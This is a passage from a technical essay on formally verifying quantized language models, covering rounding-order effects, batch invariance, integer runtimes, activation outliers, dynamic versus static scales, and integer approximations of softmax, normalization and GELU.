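| Group scale | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Weight code | 7 | −6 | 5 | 3 |
| Activation | 31 | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| Product of codes and activations | 217 | −180 | 60 | 27 |

The first group adds up to 37 and the second to 87. Both sums are exact integers. The result is

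0.13 × 37 + 0.024 × 87 = 6.898

The scales differ along the direction of the sum, so the hardware cannot add all four products as integers and scale the total at the end. It must first bring the groups to a common scale, which kernels do in floating point. *MixLLM* (2024) describes a kernel that adds integers within each group, converts each group's total to a float, and then applies the scales.

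Suppose the machine rounds to three significant decimal digits after every operation, which is slightly less precise than the 11 binary digits of a 16-bit float. If it scales the group totals and adds them, it gets 4.81 + 2.09 = 6.90. If it scales every product first, it must add 28.2, −23.4, 1.44 and 0.648. Adding them from left to right gives 6.89. Adding the first product of each group and then the second products gives 6.85, because 28.2 + 1.44 = 29.64 rounds to 29.6, losing 0.04.

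All three procedures are reasonable ways to compute with the same stored weights. In a GPTQ or AWQ model the activations are floats as well, so rounding can also occur inside a group.

With NVFP4 weights and activations, a block's contribution to a dot product can be exact. Every element is a multiple of one half, so every product is a multiple of one quarter and at most 36 in magnitude. A block's sixteen products add up to at most 2,304 quarters in magnitude. Each block scale has four significant bits, so multiplying this sum by both scales gives a number with at most 19 significant bits, which fits within the 24 of a 32-bit float. The rounding comes from adding blocks whose scales differ, and a row of 5,120 elements has 320 blocks.

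### One scale for the whole sum

Group scales cause this problem because they vary within the sum. In common 8-bit schemes, each row of activations has one scale sₐ and each output channel of the weight matrix has one scale s_w. Both factors move outside:

Σ (sₐ·aᵢ)(s_w·wᵢ) = sₐ · s_w · Σ aᵢwᵢ

The remaining sum contains only integers, so the order of addition does not affect the result unless the accumulator overflows. Chen (2026) calculates in *The Integer Alibi* that, in the models he studied, a 32-bit accumulator will not overflow for sums of up to 132,104 terms.

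The model's output can still depend on which kernel does the matrix multiplications. Chen ran an 8-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and changed only the kernel for the 8-bit matrix multiplications. Each of the two kernels reproduced its own results bit for bit, but in tests with 8, 16 and 64 prompts, the text generated with one kernel differed from the text generated with the other for every prompt.

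The integer sums could not have caused the difference, so it had to arise afterwards, when the kernels multiplied by the two scales and rounded to 16 bits. One kernel can compute (A·sₐ)·s_w and another A·(sₐ·s_w), which round differently. For identical inputs to a layer, the outputs never differed by more than one step of the 16-bit format. When Chen compared kernels for 8-bit floats, a few percent of the outputs differed, and longer sums made the differences more frequent and larger.

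*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) removes the remaining difference by restricting every scale to a power of two. As long as the result stays within the format's normal range, multiplying a float by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the order of the two multiplications no longer matters. This change increased the number of Qwen3-1.7B layers on which the two kernels agreed from 8 to all 196. The kernels also generated identical text for all eight prompts at 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Perplexity changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

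The restriction would help a group-wise model less. Each scaled group total would be exact, as in MXFP4, but adding totals with different exponents could still introduce rounding error.

The same study shows why testing cannot determine which rounding rule a kernel follows. Chen deliberately introduced five scaling and rounding faults, and four went undetected by a suite of checks. Each of the four changed an output by at most one step, and a tolerance has to allow at least that much difference between correct kernels. A verifier that needs the exact rule has to get it from the kernel's definition.

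### What goes wrong when a verifier ignores this

Verification researchers encountered this problem before anyone tried to verify language models. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied image classifiers checked with MIPVerify, a verifier described as complete. They compared five PyTorch implementations of the same convolutional layers and found that each produced a different pattern of rounding errors. For each implementation, they found images that it misclassified even though MIPVerify had certified that no such images existed. These images lay very close to the boundary of what the verifier could certify, where the margin was smaller than the rounding error.

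Jia and Rinard point out that the verification problem had no clear definition at the level of bits. They suggest quantized networks as one solution because these eliminate floating-point issues. The integer classifiers in the previous section do eliminate them, but GPTQ and AWQ models still have these issues even though they are also called quantized.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. If the order of operations can vary, one input can have several outputs, and the property being verified has to hold for all of them.

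The two-group example shows how a theoretically sound bound can fail in practice. A verifier that follows the left-to-right order, rounding its lower bound down and its upper bound up at every step, would compute bounds of 6.88 and 6.99. The real value, 6.898, lies between them, but a machine that adds in the other order returns 6.85.

Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen in standard floating-point arithmetic with any fixed rounding mode, if every order of addition is possible. Sorting the terms by size before bounding them does not solve the problem. They suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, which would rule out an efficient general method. They also prove that bounding is sound if the order is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule.

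The effect can be large. In their experiments with specially designed networks, increasing the batch size from one image to ten on the same GPU changed a classifier's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. There is no reason to expect such extreme differences in ordinary networks, but a guarantee that ignores the environment doesn't rule them out.

### Results that depend on other requests

A language model service processes requests in batches that keep changing. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes two effects that people often confuse. A program may give different results for the same batch on different runs, but the causes of this are uncommon in current language model inference. Far more often, a request's results differ because the batch around it changes, which changes the order of additions.

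*Detent* (2026) describes several ways this happens. The number of pieces into which a common attention kernel splits its sums depends on the batch. The settings of kernels for mixture-of-experts models depend on the number of tokens, and the method GPUs use to combine partial results depends on how much data they have to send. Each of these can change how the hardware groups the additions for a request whose text has not changed.

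In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in a batch can affect more than rounding. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if experts have limited capacity, those requests can influence which experts process a token. The model may then use different weights for the same prompt.

The model computes F(x, b), where x is the prompt and b describes the rest of the batch and the state of the server. A guarantee for every prompt would also have to cover every possible b, unless the operator removed the dependence on b.

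Operators can remove the variation caused by addition order. Thinking Machines Lab introduced batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports that both vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, support the approach. These kernels are slower, however. *CoRun* (2026) explains that splitting the work in a fixed way adds unnecessary steps for large batches, while never splitting it leaves much of the GPU idle for small ones. In January 2026, *LLM-42* judged the approach a poor fit for real services and found that deterministic inference was largely confined to debugging and verification. *Detent*, from November 2026, instead fixes the inputs to kernel selection and aims for close to normal speed, so lost speed is becoming a weaker reason to forgo determinism.

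*DiFR* notes that even batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, software and device type stay the same.

### The case that an integer definition always exists

A good objection to calling any of this an obstacle is that the whole model is an integer function once the order of operations is specified, even if its developers never wrote it that way. A binary floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Every finite 16-bit float, for instance, is an integer multiple of 2⁻²⁴, and that integer fits in 41 bits, including the sign. Adding two floats is then integer addition followed by a fixed rounding rule.

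The objection is correct, and the information it requires is increasingly available. Chen cites research that expresses the arithmetic of GPU matrix units as formulas for SMT solvers, and a system called Hawkeye that reproduces this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Combined with batch-invariant kernels, these advances could yield an exact definition of a GPTQ model on one type of GPU.

The definition would be much harder to use than the one for an integer classifier. An integer neuron adds everything exactly and rounds once. A neuron in the feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-32B adds 5,120 products, so a floating-point kernel that rounds after each addition rounds 5,120 times. Each rounding is also harder to encode than integer rounding, which has a constant step. The step between floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two as their magnitude grows, so an integer linear program needs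 extra binary variables to select the right step. Jia and Rinard observed that SMT solvers can in principle represent floating-point arithmetic exactly, but that the neural network verifiers of the time did not do this, for reasons of efficiency.

It would be easier to change the kernel than to verify the existing one. Group scales do not prevent exact integer sums if a designer rounds all the scales in a matrix to whole multiples of one small unit. In the example, 0.13 and 0.024 are 130 and 24 units of 0.001, and the dot product is

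130 × 37 + 24 × 87 = 6,898

units, in any order. With 8-bit activations, 4-bit codes, groups of 128 and scales of up to 16 bits, even the longest sums in Qwen2.5-32B stay below 2⁴¹, which fits easily in a 64-bit accumulator. A solver would see constant integer weights, since each scale simply multiplies the codes in its group. The price is a slightly different model and a kernel that current hardware may run more slowly. It also requires integer activations, which GPTQ and AWQ do not provide.

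### An integer runtime in practice

Working software supports the view that the gap is mainly one of engineering practice. Examples include Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and tritify, the runtime Karim used to split a 107-billion-parameter model across three machines.

The program converts existing models without retraining them. It stores each weight as one of 531,441 levels, uses 64-bit or 128-bit accumulators, and rounds ties away from zero. It replaces the non-linear functions with integer tables and an integer inverse square root. The same version of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced bit-identical logits on an Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor.

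Karim separately measured how often the integer version agreed with the original model, since identical bits do not guarantee agreement. Both versions gave the highest score to the same token at 509 of 512 positions in a test sequence. The three exceptions were near-ties, but even one changed token can change the rest of a reply. If no logit changes by more than ε, the top token stays the same whenever it leads by more than 2ε. The largest change here was 0.21, so a lead of 0.42 or less could be lost.

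A complete definition of a model has to include even its tiny constants. The published settings for OLMoE-1B-7B omit ε, a constant used in its normalization. An early version of tritify used 10⁻⁶ instead of the standard software's 10⁻⁵, and it chose the same experts as the reference in only 45.5% of cases. With 10⁻⁵, it matched the reference in 508 of 512 cases.

As a substitute for a GPTQ or AWQ model, tritify has clear limits. Its weights take about 20 bits each, so the converted Qwen2.5-0.5B is 1.25 times as large as the 16-bit original, whereas a GPTQ or AWQ version would be a fraction of the original's size. Karim does not claim that tritify runs faster than ordinary inference. On three machines, the 107-billion-parameter model took 633.6 seconds to process a short question and generate a seven-token answer. A proof about this integer version would not apply to the same model running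 through Marlin, which computes a different function.

The remaining weakness concerns the first condition. The program sets one activation scale for a whole matrix from its largest value, so a different batch, or a different division of the prompt into steps, can change every code. Karim measured this effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where it changed the output bits but none of the chosen tokens. Barry's detllm, a separate project, avoids the problem on Qwen3-0.6B. Its integer logits are the same for any batch or schedule, and match across two generations of NVIDIA GPUs and across AMD, Intel and Apple processors.

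## Activation outliers and scales chosen at run time

Many programs that run language models, including Karim's integer runtime, compute activation scales from each input because a few activations are far larger than the rest. A scale fixed in advance must either clip these outliers or be so coarse that most other activations get codes near 0. Computing the scale from the input avoids this tradeoff, but it makes every code depend on the largest activation, which breaks the second condition for exact verification.

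### Outlier channels, massive activations and attention sinks

A channel is one position in the row of numbers that a model keeps for each token. An outlier channel holds large values for most tokens. A massive activation is a single huge number in one channel at one token. An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning, and it often has a massive activation.

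In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted a channel as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, such values appeared in every layer and at 75% of token positions. One sequence contained about 150,000 of them, all in six channels. Setting those channels to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%. Ordinary 8-bit quantization, with a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights, raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 16.48.

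Sun, Chen and colleagues described the second phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among about 40,000 activations, always in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. Using a definition like that of Dettmers and colleagues, they also identified 10 outlier channels in this model, none of which was 1415 or 2533.

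The model depends on these few numbers, but they carry hardly any information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite, while replacing them with their average values left perplexity on one test set unchanged at 5.47.

Massive activations are still common. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found them in 20 of 24 recent models. A model's largest activation depended more on its family than on its size. It was 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B and 30,848 in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, but only 132 in one of the Qwen3.5 models.

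### Where massive activations come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add these huge values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers. A few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of opposite sign.

The outliers usually come from a feed-forward block. For the affected tokens, SiLU barely changes its input, so the block multiplies one linear function of the row h by another. In the affected channels, the result depends mostly on a single direction s and is roughly λ(s · h)² for a large constant λ. A row that points along s therefore produces a huge output, while most other rows produce almost nothing. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to one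 input channel of one feed-forward block, at a position that is the same for every input to a given model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the effect to the normalization and feed-forward weights of a single layer.

The first token triggers massive activations because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, 98.4% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed them first.

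The first token's row depends only on that token, so if every prompt starts with the same one, a verifier can treat the row as a known constant in every layer. If the first token can vary, the verifier has only one case to consider per vocabulary entry. Solberg's conversion program runs all of them to check that the fixed number ranges are wide enough. Periods and line breaks are harder to handle this way because their positions depend on the prompt.

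### Training models without them

Developers can also train a model that has no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| A second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
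| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head, computed from the current row | 10.1 | 186 |

None of these changes made the model worse at predicting text. DynamicTanh is particularly well suited to verification because it acts on one number at a time, whereas RMSNorm makes each output depend on the whole row. The gate probably works because it lets a head contribute nothing without directing its attention to a sink.

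Other changes to attention have similar effects. Sun, Chen and colleagues added trainable keys and values that do not depend on the input, and the trained model had no massive activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that reduced outliers with gated attention or a clipped softmax. By contrast, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that a small model trained with a dedicated sink token still had an attention sink, but in a known position.

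These experiments make static scales more plausible for future models but do not establish that they would work. The table gives only the largest activation, which is weak evidence about outlier channels with values of 10 or 20, and the perplexities are for unquantized models.

### How one activation changes another's code

Suppose a program quantizes the row (3, −5, 2, 600) to 8 bits with the scale max/127, where max is the largest magnitude in the row. The scale is 600/127 ≈ 4.72, and the codes are (1, −1, 0, 127). After dequantization, the 3 becomes about 4.72, the −5 becomes about −4.72, and the 2 becomes 0.

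Now let the last entry lie anywhere from 500 to 700 while the others stay the same. The code q of the entry 2 has to satisfy

(q − ½) · m ≤ 2 · 127 < (q + ½) · m

where m is the row's maximum. The code is 1 if m is at most 508, and 0 if m is larger. An entry that never changed therefore has two possible codes.

With a static scale, m would be a constant and the inequality would be linear, but a dynamic scale makes q · m a bilinear term. The solver can avoid this term by splitting the problem into two linear cases, one with q = 1 and m ≤ 508 and the other with q = 0 and m > 508. But the program uses m again after the matrix multiplication, when it multiplies the accumulator by m/127. Both factors depend on the input, so fixing the codes of the other entries does not remove this product.

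In the example, the last entry is always the largest. In general, a solver may have to consider cases where any of the 5,120 entries in a row of Qwen2.5-32B activations is the largest in magnitude, with either sign. A separate scale for each token confines this problem to one row. If all tokens share a scale, a massive activation at the first token changes the codes of every other token.

Dynamic scales do not require floating point. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *I-LLM*, compute them with integers alone, storing each scale as one 8-bit integer divided by a power of two. Their scale depends on both the largest and the smallest value in the row, p_max and p_min, and an 8-bit code is

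round(255 · (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min))

This is an exact integer definition, so it can meet the first condition for verification but still fail the second. It is also harder to encode than max/127, because each code depends on both the row's minimum and its maximum.

### Splitting outliers off and smoothing them

In LLM.int8(), Dettmers and colleagues multiply every channel containing a value above 6 in 16-bit floating point and the other channels in 8 bits. More than 99.9% of the values remain in 8 bits, and the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter model returned to 12.45.

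In the worked row, the 600 moves to the 16-bit part. The rest of the row has a maximum of 5, and its codes become (76, −127, 51). These codes no longer change as the last entry moves from 500 to 700, so the split removes the coupling here. But the program chooses the 16-bit channels during the run, so an activation that can fall on either side of 6 creates a new case, and one large value moves its channel into 16 bits for every token in the matrix. A designer could solve this problem by fixing the list of channels in advance. The 16-bit products also bring back the rounding problems of floating-point sums, which a designer could solve by using wider integers instead.

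*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) builds on the observation that an outlier channel is large at nearly every token. In simulated 8-bit quantization of a model with 66 billion parameters, using one activation scale per token reduced average accuracy from 69.5% to 32.9%, while using one per channel kept it at 69.4%. Fast integer kernels cannot use channel scales for activations because these scales differ between terms of the sum, as group scales for weights do.

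SmoothQuant avoids this with the same kind of rescaling as AWQ. It divides channel j of the activations by

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

where the maximum of the activations Xⱼ comes from sample text, and α, often 0.5, determines how much of the difficulty moves into the weights. An earlier layer can usually absorb the division, so a verifier sees only different constant weights, and smoothing by itself adds nothing to the encoding.

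However, smoothing can increase the number of cases when it is combined with a dynamic scale. Suppose the sample maxima are 3, 5, 2 and 600, the largest weight in each channel is 1, and α is 0.5. The smoothed row is (1.73, −2.24, 1.41, 24.5), and its codes are (9, −12, 7, 127), which are much more accurate than the unsmoothed codes (1, −1, 0, 127). But as the last entry of the original row goes from 500 to 700, the other three codes pass through 11 combinations with smoothing and two without, because finer codes change more often when the scale moves. Smoothing helps verification only if it makes a static scale accurate enough to use.

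### Rotations

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) spreads outliers across channels by multiplying each row by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the row's length. It uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude. With four channels the entries are ±½, and the row in the worked example becomes (300, −295, −302, 303). Its scale halves to about 2.39. In a row of 5,120 entries, the same kind of rotation would reduce a lone outlier by a factor of about 72.

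The rotation does not change what the unquantized model computes, because RMSNorm divides each row by a measure of its length, which the rotation preserves, and the next weight matrix can include the inverse rotation. Most of the work can therefore happen before deployment. Solberg rotates Qwen2.5-32B this way, and the rotation is probably necessary. Chen, Tian and colleagues measured activations as large as 22,144 in the instruction-tuned version, but Solberg's 24-bit residual stream, with 10 fractional bits, holds values only up to 8,192. Rotation would spread an activation of 22,144 over 5,120 channels, at about 310 per channel.

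Merging a rotation into the weights adds nothing to an exact encoding, since the weights remain constants. But QuaRot also performs some rotations at run time, in the feed-forward block and in attention. A solver can represent these because they are linear, but Ashkboos and colleagues compute the feed-forward rotation in full precision, and a verifier would need an integer version. With 8-bit activations, it may be possible to leave out the run-time rotations. *SpinQuant* (2024), which learns its rotations, reports an average accuracy of 72.2% without run-time rotations and 72.7% with them for a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. With 4-bit activations, the figures were 61.0% and 71.0%.

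Rotations do not completely solve the problem of massive activations. *DFRot* (2024) finds that random Hadamard matrices work clearly better than other random rotations for 4-bit activations, but that the difference disappears when the tokens with massive activations stay in 16 bits. QuaRot still chooses activation scales at run time, so it needs a further change to make them static.

Whether a rotation helps or hurts bound propagation is less clear. Let the last entry of the worked row vary from 500 to 700 again. Before the rotation, one entry is uncertain and three are known exactly. Afterwards, all four can move, each across a range of 100. The next layer has to recover the original 2 as

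(r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − r₄) / 2

where r₁ to r₄ are the rotated entries. If the verifier has recorded only their separate ranges, it concludes that this value lies between −98 and 102, although it is always 2 apart from rounding. A verifier that writes each rotated entry as a linear expression in the original input avoids this loss.

Rotation may also help a verifier, because a smaller scale means less rounding error for the bounds to cover. In a real model with merged rotations, the unrotated row is never computed. The verifier therefore computes the rotated ranges directly from the preceding layer, and these need not be looser than the unrotated ones would have been. The work on rotations described here is about accuracy and efficiency, and it doesn't establish which of these effects would be larger in a verifier.

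### What static scales cost

A static scale removes the coupling, so each code depends only on its own activation, as in the small classifiers. The program clips out-of-range values. The question is how much accuracy the model loses.

Studies disagree about how well static scales work after smoothing. Xiao and colleagues report that SmoothQuant preserved the accuracy of OPT-175B even with one static scale for each activation matrix. Hu and colleagues, who worked with the later LLaMA models, found that activations still varied considerably between tokens after smoothing and that static scales caused large errors. Massive activations may explain part of the disagreement, because smoothing divides a channel by the same constant at every token and so cannot help much with a channel that is enormous only at the first token.

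A static scale can prevent all clipping after normalization, but it is too coarse to be attractive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that before the learned gain is applied, no entry can exceed the square root of the row's length, which is about 71.6 for 5,120 entries. A scale of 71.6/127 ≈ 0.56 would cover every possible input, but a typical entry, with a magnitude of about 1, would get a code of about 2.

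Training can probably recover some of the loss. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that calibrating fixed ranges is insufficient when training quantizes both weights and activations, and describes methods that learn the clipping limits or step sizes instead. Learned step sizes can stay fixed after training, so a verifier can treat them as constants. Another approach is to handle the few exceptional tokens separately. *PrefixQuant* (2024), which Chen, Tian and colleagues cite, claims in its subtitle that static quantization beats dynamic quantization when the outliers are in a prefix. The averaging experiment on LLaMA2-7B also suggests that a designer could store massive activations as constants and exclude them from the scale.

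Solberg's integer model uses static scales for queries, keys and values, and dynamic ones for most other activations. Its greedy choice matches that of the 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. Solberg attributes about a third of the perplexity gap to the 8-bit queries and keys, but that share includes the effect of low precision as well as that of static scales. The choice of static scale clearly matters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, dividing the available range differently between queries and keys removed 53% of the gap, without any dynamic scale.

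Fixed ranges can also leave a function undefined for some inputs. Solberg's model saturates queries, keys and values at ±127, but it does not clip the input to SiLU, and the program stops if that input exceeds a fixed limit. A proof about every prompt in a set would have to show that no prompt causes the input to exceed this limit, or treat stopping as a possible outcome.

### Restricting dynamic scales to powers of two

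Solberg's dynamic scales are a compromise. Each row gets the scale 2ᵉ, where e is the smallest exponent at which every code fits between −127 and 127. If the last entry in the worked row is a whole number, there are two possibilities.

| Last entry | Exponent | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 509 | 2 | (1, −1, 1, 125 to 127) |
| 510 to 700 | 3 | (0, −1, 0, 64 to 88) |

The rule max/127 also gives the entry 2 two possible codes, but it has a different scale for each of the 201 possible values of the last entry. The power-of-two rule has only two scales. Within each case the scale is constant, so the rounding is linear and the later multiplication by the scale is a fixed shift. However, the power-of-two rule is less precise. When the maximum is 600, the step is 8 instead of 4.72, and in the worst case it is about twice as large as necessary.

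The number of possible exponents does not grow with the length of the row. When Solberg's model quantizes a row of accumulators, the exponent can range from 2 to 22, so there are at most 21 cases. A solver can use one yes-or-no variable for each case, much as QVIP does for the possible outputs of a neuron.

Requiring the exponent to be the smallest possible one is more awkward to express. All entries must fit at e, which gives a list of linear constraints, and at least one entry must not fit at e − 1. In a proof of inference, the prover identifies such an entry, but a solver has to consider all the candidates. The solver could drop the second condition and allow larger exponents as well. Verification would still be sound, because the true exponent remains among those allowed, but it would no longer be complete.

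Massive activations may even make this easier. The largest activation that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. If a program quantized the row containing this activation directly with Solberg's rule, any maximum from 2,040 up to 4,080 would give the exponent 5 and a step of 32. The exponent would almost never change, and nearly every other entry in the row would get the code 0. The standard deviation doesn't bound the maximum, so a verifier would still have to prove that the maximum stays in this range.

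An ordinary token can have many cases overall even when each row has few. Each layer of Solberg's Qwen2.5-32B computes five such exponents for every token: two for the residual stream, one for the attention output and two in the feed-forward block. That makes 320 exponents over 64 layers, so if the bounds leave two possible values for each, a single token has up to 2³²⁰ combinations. Most of them may be impossible, but the solver has to rule them out, and it can do so with little computation only while the bounds on each row remain narrow.

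## Integer versions of softmax, layer normalization and GELU

Softmax, normalization and the curved activation function in a transformer's feed-forward block have no obvious integer form, even when every scale is a known constant. In a matrix multiplication, the hardware can apply the scale afterwards, but it cannot do so in these steps because e^(s·q) is not s·e^q. An integer-only model therefore needs a specially designed integer function for each step, and several such functions exist.

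The first of these schemes were for models with layer normalization and an activation function called GELU:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √var(x) + βᵢ

GELU(x) = x/2 · (1 + erf(x/√2))

Here β is a learned offset, and erf is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Current language models such as Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean, and SiLU, which has a similar shape to GELU. These replacements make little difference to a verifier, because both normalizations need a square root and a division that depend on the whole row, and both activations are nonlinear functions of a single number.

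### Second-order polynomials

*I-BERT* (Kim, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) converts RoBERTa, a language model that people fine-tune for tasks such as classifying sentences, to integer arithmetic. It approximates GELU and the exponential in softmax with polynomials, which hardware can evaluate by adding and multiplying integers. The polynomials have degree two because a higher degree would make overflow more likely.

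Their softmax first subtracts the row's largest score from every score, so that no exponent is positive. It then writes each difference as −z · ln 2 + p, where z is a whole number and p lies between −ln 2 and 0. The exponential is then eᵖ divided by 2ᶻ, and the division is just a shift. Only eᵖ needs an approximation, over a short range:

eᵖ ≈ 0.3585 · (p + 1.353)² + 0.344

The largest error is 0.0019, about half of one step when 8-bit codes cover the range from 0 to 1.

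For GELU, they approximate the S-shaped curve for positive u by

erf(u) ≈ 1 − 0.2888 · (min(u, 1.769) − 1.769)²

and flip the sign for negative u. The resulting GELU is off by at most 0.018 for inputs between −4 and 4.

Layer normalization needs the square root of an integer n. I-BERT starts from a power of two and repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(xᵢ + ⌊n/xᵢ⌋) / 2⌋

until the value stops falling. For n = 200 the values are 16, 14 and 14, so the result is 14. Kim and colleagues report that this takes at most four iterations for a 32-bit integer.

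After fine-tuning, the integer version of RoBERTa-Large averaged 89.5 on a set of language tasks, compared with 89.0 for the floating-point version. On four of these tasks, the model scored 92.7 with the approximate GELU and 92.3 with the exact one, a difference Kim and colleagues could not explain. A model can therefore perform well even when its integer functions differ from the originals.

### Shifts and straight lines

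Li and Gu (2022), in *I-ViT*, wanted to avoid the multiplications too. Their scheme, for transformers that classify images, replaces eˣ by a power of two. This requires multiplying x by log₂ e ≈ 1.4427, which they approximate as 1 + 1/2 − 1/16 with two shifts:

x · log₂ e ≈ x + (x >> 1) − (x >> 4)

The whole part of the new exponent becomes a shift. For the fractional part f, they replace 2⁻ᶠ by the straight line 1 − f/2, which is off by up to 0.043, more than 20 times I-BERT's largest error. To turn an exponential E into an 8-bit softmax weight, they compute

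(⌊2ᴹ/D⌋ · E) >> (M − 7)

where D is the sum of the row's exponentials and M is a large constant. The weight is in units of 1/128.

In I-LLM, the scheme for language models with dynamic scales, Hu and colleagues use the same straight line. The scale is m/2ᵏ, and the program computes m and k during the run. The exponential halves about every 2ᵏ/(m · log₂ e) steps of the code, and the program has to divide by this number to find the size of the shift. The number depends on the input in I-LLM, whereas it is constant in I-ViT.

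I-LLM also clips any score more than 15 below the row's maximum to exactly 15 below. In a test with 6-bit weights and activations, perplexity was about 5.9 with the clip and over 60,000 without it. Unlike the earlier schemes, I-LLM covers RMSNorm and SiLU. It finds square roots one bit at a time, in a fixed number of steps.

GELU is close to x · σ(1.702x), and SiLU is x · σ(x), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). I-ViT and I-LLM compute σ as a ratio of exponentials, and they first subtract the largest value in the input to prevent overflow. The subtraction cancels out in real arithmetic, but it changes the rounding in integer arithmetic. Suppose the scale is 1/16, so the code 16 represents 1. If 16 is the largest entry, I-ViT's GELU maps it to 1,712, in units of 1/2,048. If another entry rises to 24, the same 16 maps to 1,696. Because each output now depends on the whole input, a verifier can no longer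 encode the function as a table with one input.

### Tables

Solberg calls the integer function behind his version of Qwen2.5-32B F_O. It replaces every curve with a fixed table.

| Table | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | distance x below the row's maximum, from 0 to 2²³ − 1 | 1,024 · e^(−ux) |
| SiLU | c, from −2¹⁴ to 2¹⁴ | SiLU as a 16-bit integer |
| Inverse square root | δ, from 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ − 1 | 127 · 2¹⁵ / √δ |
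| Reciprocal | δ, from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ − 1 | 2³² / δ |

The constant u converts score units to real values and is the same for every head and layer. The entries for the exponential and SiLU are correctly rounded, meaning each is the integer nearest to the true value. The conversion program computes them in double precision, then uses 60 digits to recompute any entry that falls within 10⁻⁴ of a rounding boundary. The tables are therefore the same on any machine.

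The sum of squares in RMSNorm can be far larger than 2¹⁶, so F_O takes out a power of two before using the table. For a row of 8-bit codes qᵢ, it computes

Σ = q₁² + q₂² + … + 1

and finds the exponent e for which δ = ⌊Σ/2²ᵉ⌋ falls within the table's range. It looks up μ for this δ, and each normalized code is qᵢ · μ / 2¹⁵, rounded to the nearest integer. A later shift accounts for e. The row (76, −127, 51) gives Σ = 24,507, which is already in range. The table returns 26,583, and the normalized codes are (62, −103, 41).

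To apply softmax, F_O multiplies the value vectors by the unnormalized exponentials, which are integers from 0 to 1,024, and adds up the products. It then multiplies the total by a reciprocal from the table to divide it by the sum of the exponentials. Unlike the other schemes, it never computes the softmax weights themselves.

F_O has no loops that run until a condition is met, so a verifier can write one formula for each prompt length, with the same operations in the same order for any tokens. Solberg also proves that wherever F_O is defined, it has exactly one output and every intermediate value stays within a stated range. These ranges determine the widths that a bit-vector encoding needs.

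### Three scores under two definitions

With a scale of 1/16, for example, the score codes 12, 6 and 0 represent 0.75, 0.375 and 0. Subtracting the maximum code from each gives 0, −6 and −12.

In I-ViT, the code −6 becomes −6 − 3 + 1 = −8, where the last term is +1 because a right shift rounds negative numbers down. The exponential halves every 16 steps, so −8 is halfway to the first halving, and the straight-line approximation gives 16 − 4 = 12, where 16 represents 1. The code −12 becomes −17, which is one halving and one further step. The line gives 15 for the further step, and the halving reduces it to 7.5. Shifting every value left by one place first avoids the fraction, so the exponentials are 32, 24 and 15.

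In I-BERT's integer exponential, ln 2 is 11 steps, and the polynomial becomes (p + 21)² + 245. For the code −6, p is −6 and the result is 15² + 245 = 470. The code −12 is −11 − 1, so p is −1 and the result must be halved once. The polynomial gives 20² + 245 = 645, and a right shift by one bit reduces this to 322.

I-BERT's published algorithm does not give a width or a rounding rule for the final division, so the table uses I-ViT's division for both schemes, with M = 20.

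| Score code | 12 | 6 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-ViT, exponentials | 32 | 24 | 15 |
| I-ViT, weights | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| I-BERT, exponentials | 686 | 470 | 322 |
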